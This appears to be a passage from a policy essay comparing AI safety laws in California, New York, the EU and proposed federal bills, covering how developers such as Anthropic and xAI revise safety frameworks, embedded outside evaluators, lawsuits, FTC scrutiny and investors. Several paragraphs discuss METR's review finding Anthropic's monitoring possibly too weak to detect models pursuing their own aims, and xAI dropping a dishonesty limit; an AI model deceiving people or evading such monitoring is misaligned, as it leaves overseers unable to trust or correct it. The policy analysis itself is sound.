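| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, with reasons given to the AI Office, but the Act's own duties still apply |

Under the two state laws, a developer faces more serious consequences for breaking a promise than for withdrawing it. A company that ignores its framework risks a lawsuit from the state's Attorney General, but if it rewrites the framework first, it has to explain the change only if it is a "material modification", a term that California's law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer in Europe gains less by rewriting its framework, because it must still reduce severe risks whatever the document contains.

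The American fines are also small. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, California's maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while 3% of turnover would be $600 million. The public sees less of the European process, however. California requires developers to publish reports that go directly to regulators under the EU Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

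Developers' own staff may be California's best source of information. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report lawbreaking by their employer to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But this protection covers only people whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed that a test had been skipped would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

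Both states settled for less than some legislators wanted. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". New York's legislature first passed a bill that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed a weaker law after pressure from the technology industry, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews, 2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* notes that the final version also reduced the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

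*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states. The most demanding bills failed, and those that copied what companies already did became law. Much of the content of AI law therefore came from voluntary pledges. If a company now dropped its pledge to publish a framework, California law would still require it to publish one.

That protection covers only part of responsible AI. Neither state law deals with biased lending software or with a bank that quietly deletes its AI principles. The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring and lending, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

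### Bills that would add verification

Two New York bills would address the main weaknesses of the RAISE Act. One would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks, and was in committee in May 2026 (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). The other would make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework and where the framework was too vague to judge. It would publish a summary, and the Attorney General could read the full report. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, when they would have to use a state-accredited one. They could never make payment depend on the result. The bill went to committee in July.

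Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
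- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Under any of the three bills, a developer couldn't escape oversight by rewriting its framework, because the government could still block its model. Federal law could also weaken existing state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacts measures at least as rigorous as the strongest ones in the company's own proposal. The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

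### Anthropic's two safety documents

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to run 20 named tests before each release and skips one, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs five. Only the first has clearly broken the law, although it did far more testing.

Anthropic is the main example of this problem. When it endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as one of the existing practices that the law would formalise. It then wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and released it on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

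The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that the law therefore doesn't enforce the detailed promises in the voluntary policy, while the framework it does enforce leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion.

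Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to meet legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This separation makes some sense, because if every ambitious goal became legally binding on publication, a careful company would publish fewer of them, and outsiders would learn less about what it was trying to do.

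Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than ten weeks afterwards, the company dropped its promise to pause. That promise was in its voluntary policy, so the law's rule on changing a framework did not apply. Anthropic voluntarily explained the change at length.

The voluntary policy may still have some legal force. SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic told the public that it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, the Attorney General could probably sue. The ban would not stop the company from changing the policy and saying so.

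xAI used a single document and ended up in a similar place. Its 50% limit on dishonesty became legally enforceable in January 2026, and the company removed it in June. xAI may have had other reasons, but the change also made the framework much harder to violate.

### Whether the law should set the standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, has defended laws that leave the details to companies. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead of technocrats. If so, it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little.

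xAI's limit is a good illustration of Ball's point. Had California written a maximum score on the MASK honesty test into law in 2025, it would have fixed a test that xAI modified within months and that critics considered almost irrelevant to catastrophe. Developers would have spent effort on passing it, and legislators might have taken years to replace it.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards but objects to companies writing their own. In American financial reporting, an expert non-profit board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would specify the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

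Ball's argument is strong against fixed numbers in a statute but much weaker against verification, because an inspector can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised even if the state didn't choose those tests. Gallagher replies that a company will easily pass an audit of a framework written to be easy to pass, which is probably true of Anthropic's framework. New York's verification bill would help a little, since the verifier would have to point out vague passages, but the developer wouldn't have to rewrite them.

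### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators debated verification, two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

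OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what such access can reveal, although METR must have done most of the work before the new arrangement began. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk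 if it were higher.

If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard it has promised. A reader who saw only Anthropic's grade for itself would have missed this, which is the most important point.

The review also shows what redaction can hide. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that conclusion, but even a narrow redaction can remove the facts others would need to check it.

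There is slight evidence that this kind of scrutiny affects what companies do. On 5 November METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had until October 2025. Five days later Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. It cited its own forecasts, so METR's work may have made no difference, but the company would have found it awkward to keep denying the acceleration.

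Outside evaluators have less power over AI companies than bank examiners have over banks. A bank must admit its examiners by law, and they report to an authority that can penalise it. METR has inside access only because Anthropic invited it, and it can only publish. California's Attorney General can pursue penalties but has no inspectors. The evaluators' access is itself a voluntary commitment, and a company could narrow it when it becomes inconvenient.

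### Lawsuits, consumer protection and investors

Courts can make a company pay for harm whether or not the company promised to prevent it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. The company may already have been planning them, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up their release.

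Liability is less useful against catastrophes, because nobody can sue until the harm has happened and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. The state laws add little liability, since only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties and the RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

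Companies can also benefit in lawsuits from appearing careful. King and Lenox suggested that, after an accident, a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. An AI developer could use its safety framework in the same way, unless the injured party could show that the company hadn't followed it. A verifier's report would be useful evidence for either side, which is another reason for verification.

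The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against a company for deceiving the public before anyone is hurt. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The warning is evidence that the company takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that the company has changed anything yet.

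Investigating a company over its commitments can lead it to drop them. During the ESG backlash, Wells Fargo got out of a state investigation, brought partly under consumer-protection law, by ending its climate targets. If the FTC punishes AI developers for safety statements that turn out to be inaccurate, some will improve their safeguards, but others may just make fewer statements. Laws that require developers to publish a safety framework limit how much they can leave unsaid, although the framework can still be vague.

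Investors are the last group with power over these companies. The best evidence that they matter is still the study of distracted fund managers in China, whose influence came from the threat to sell. Fortune reported that Anthropic's October 2026 plan to list its shares gives the public almost no control, so its future shareholders will have to rely on that threat too. They could sell if a safety scandal threatened profits, but they could equally sell if a delay for safety let a rival get ahead.
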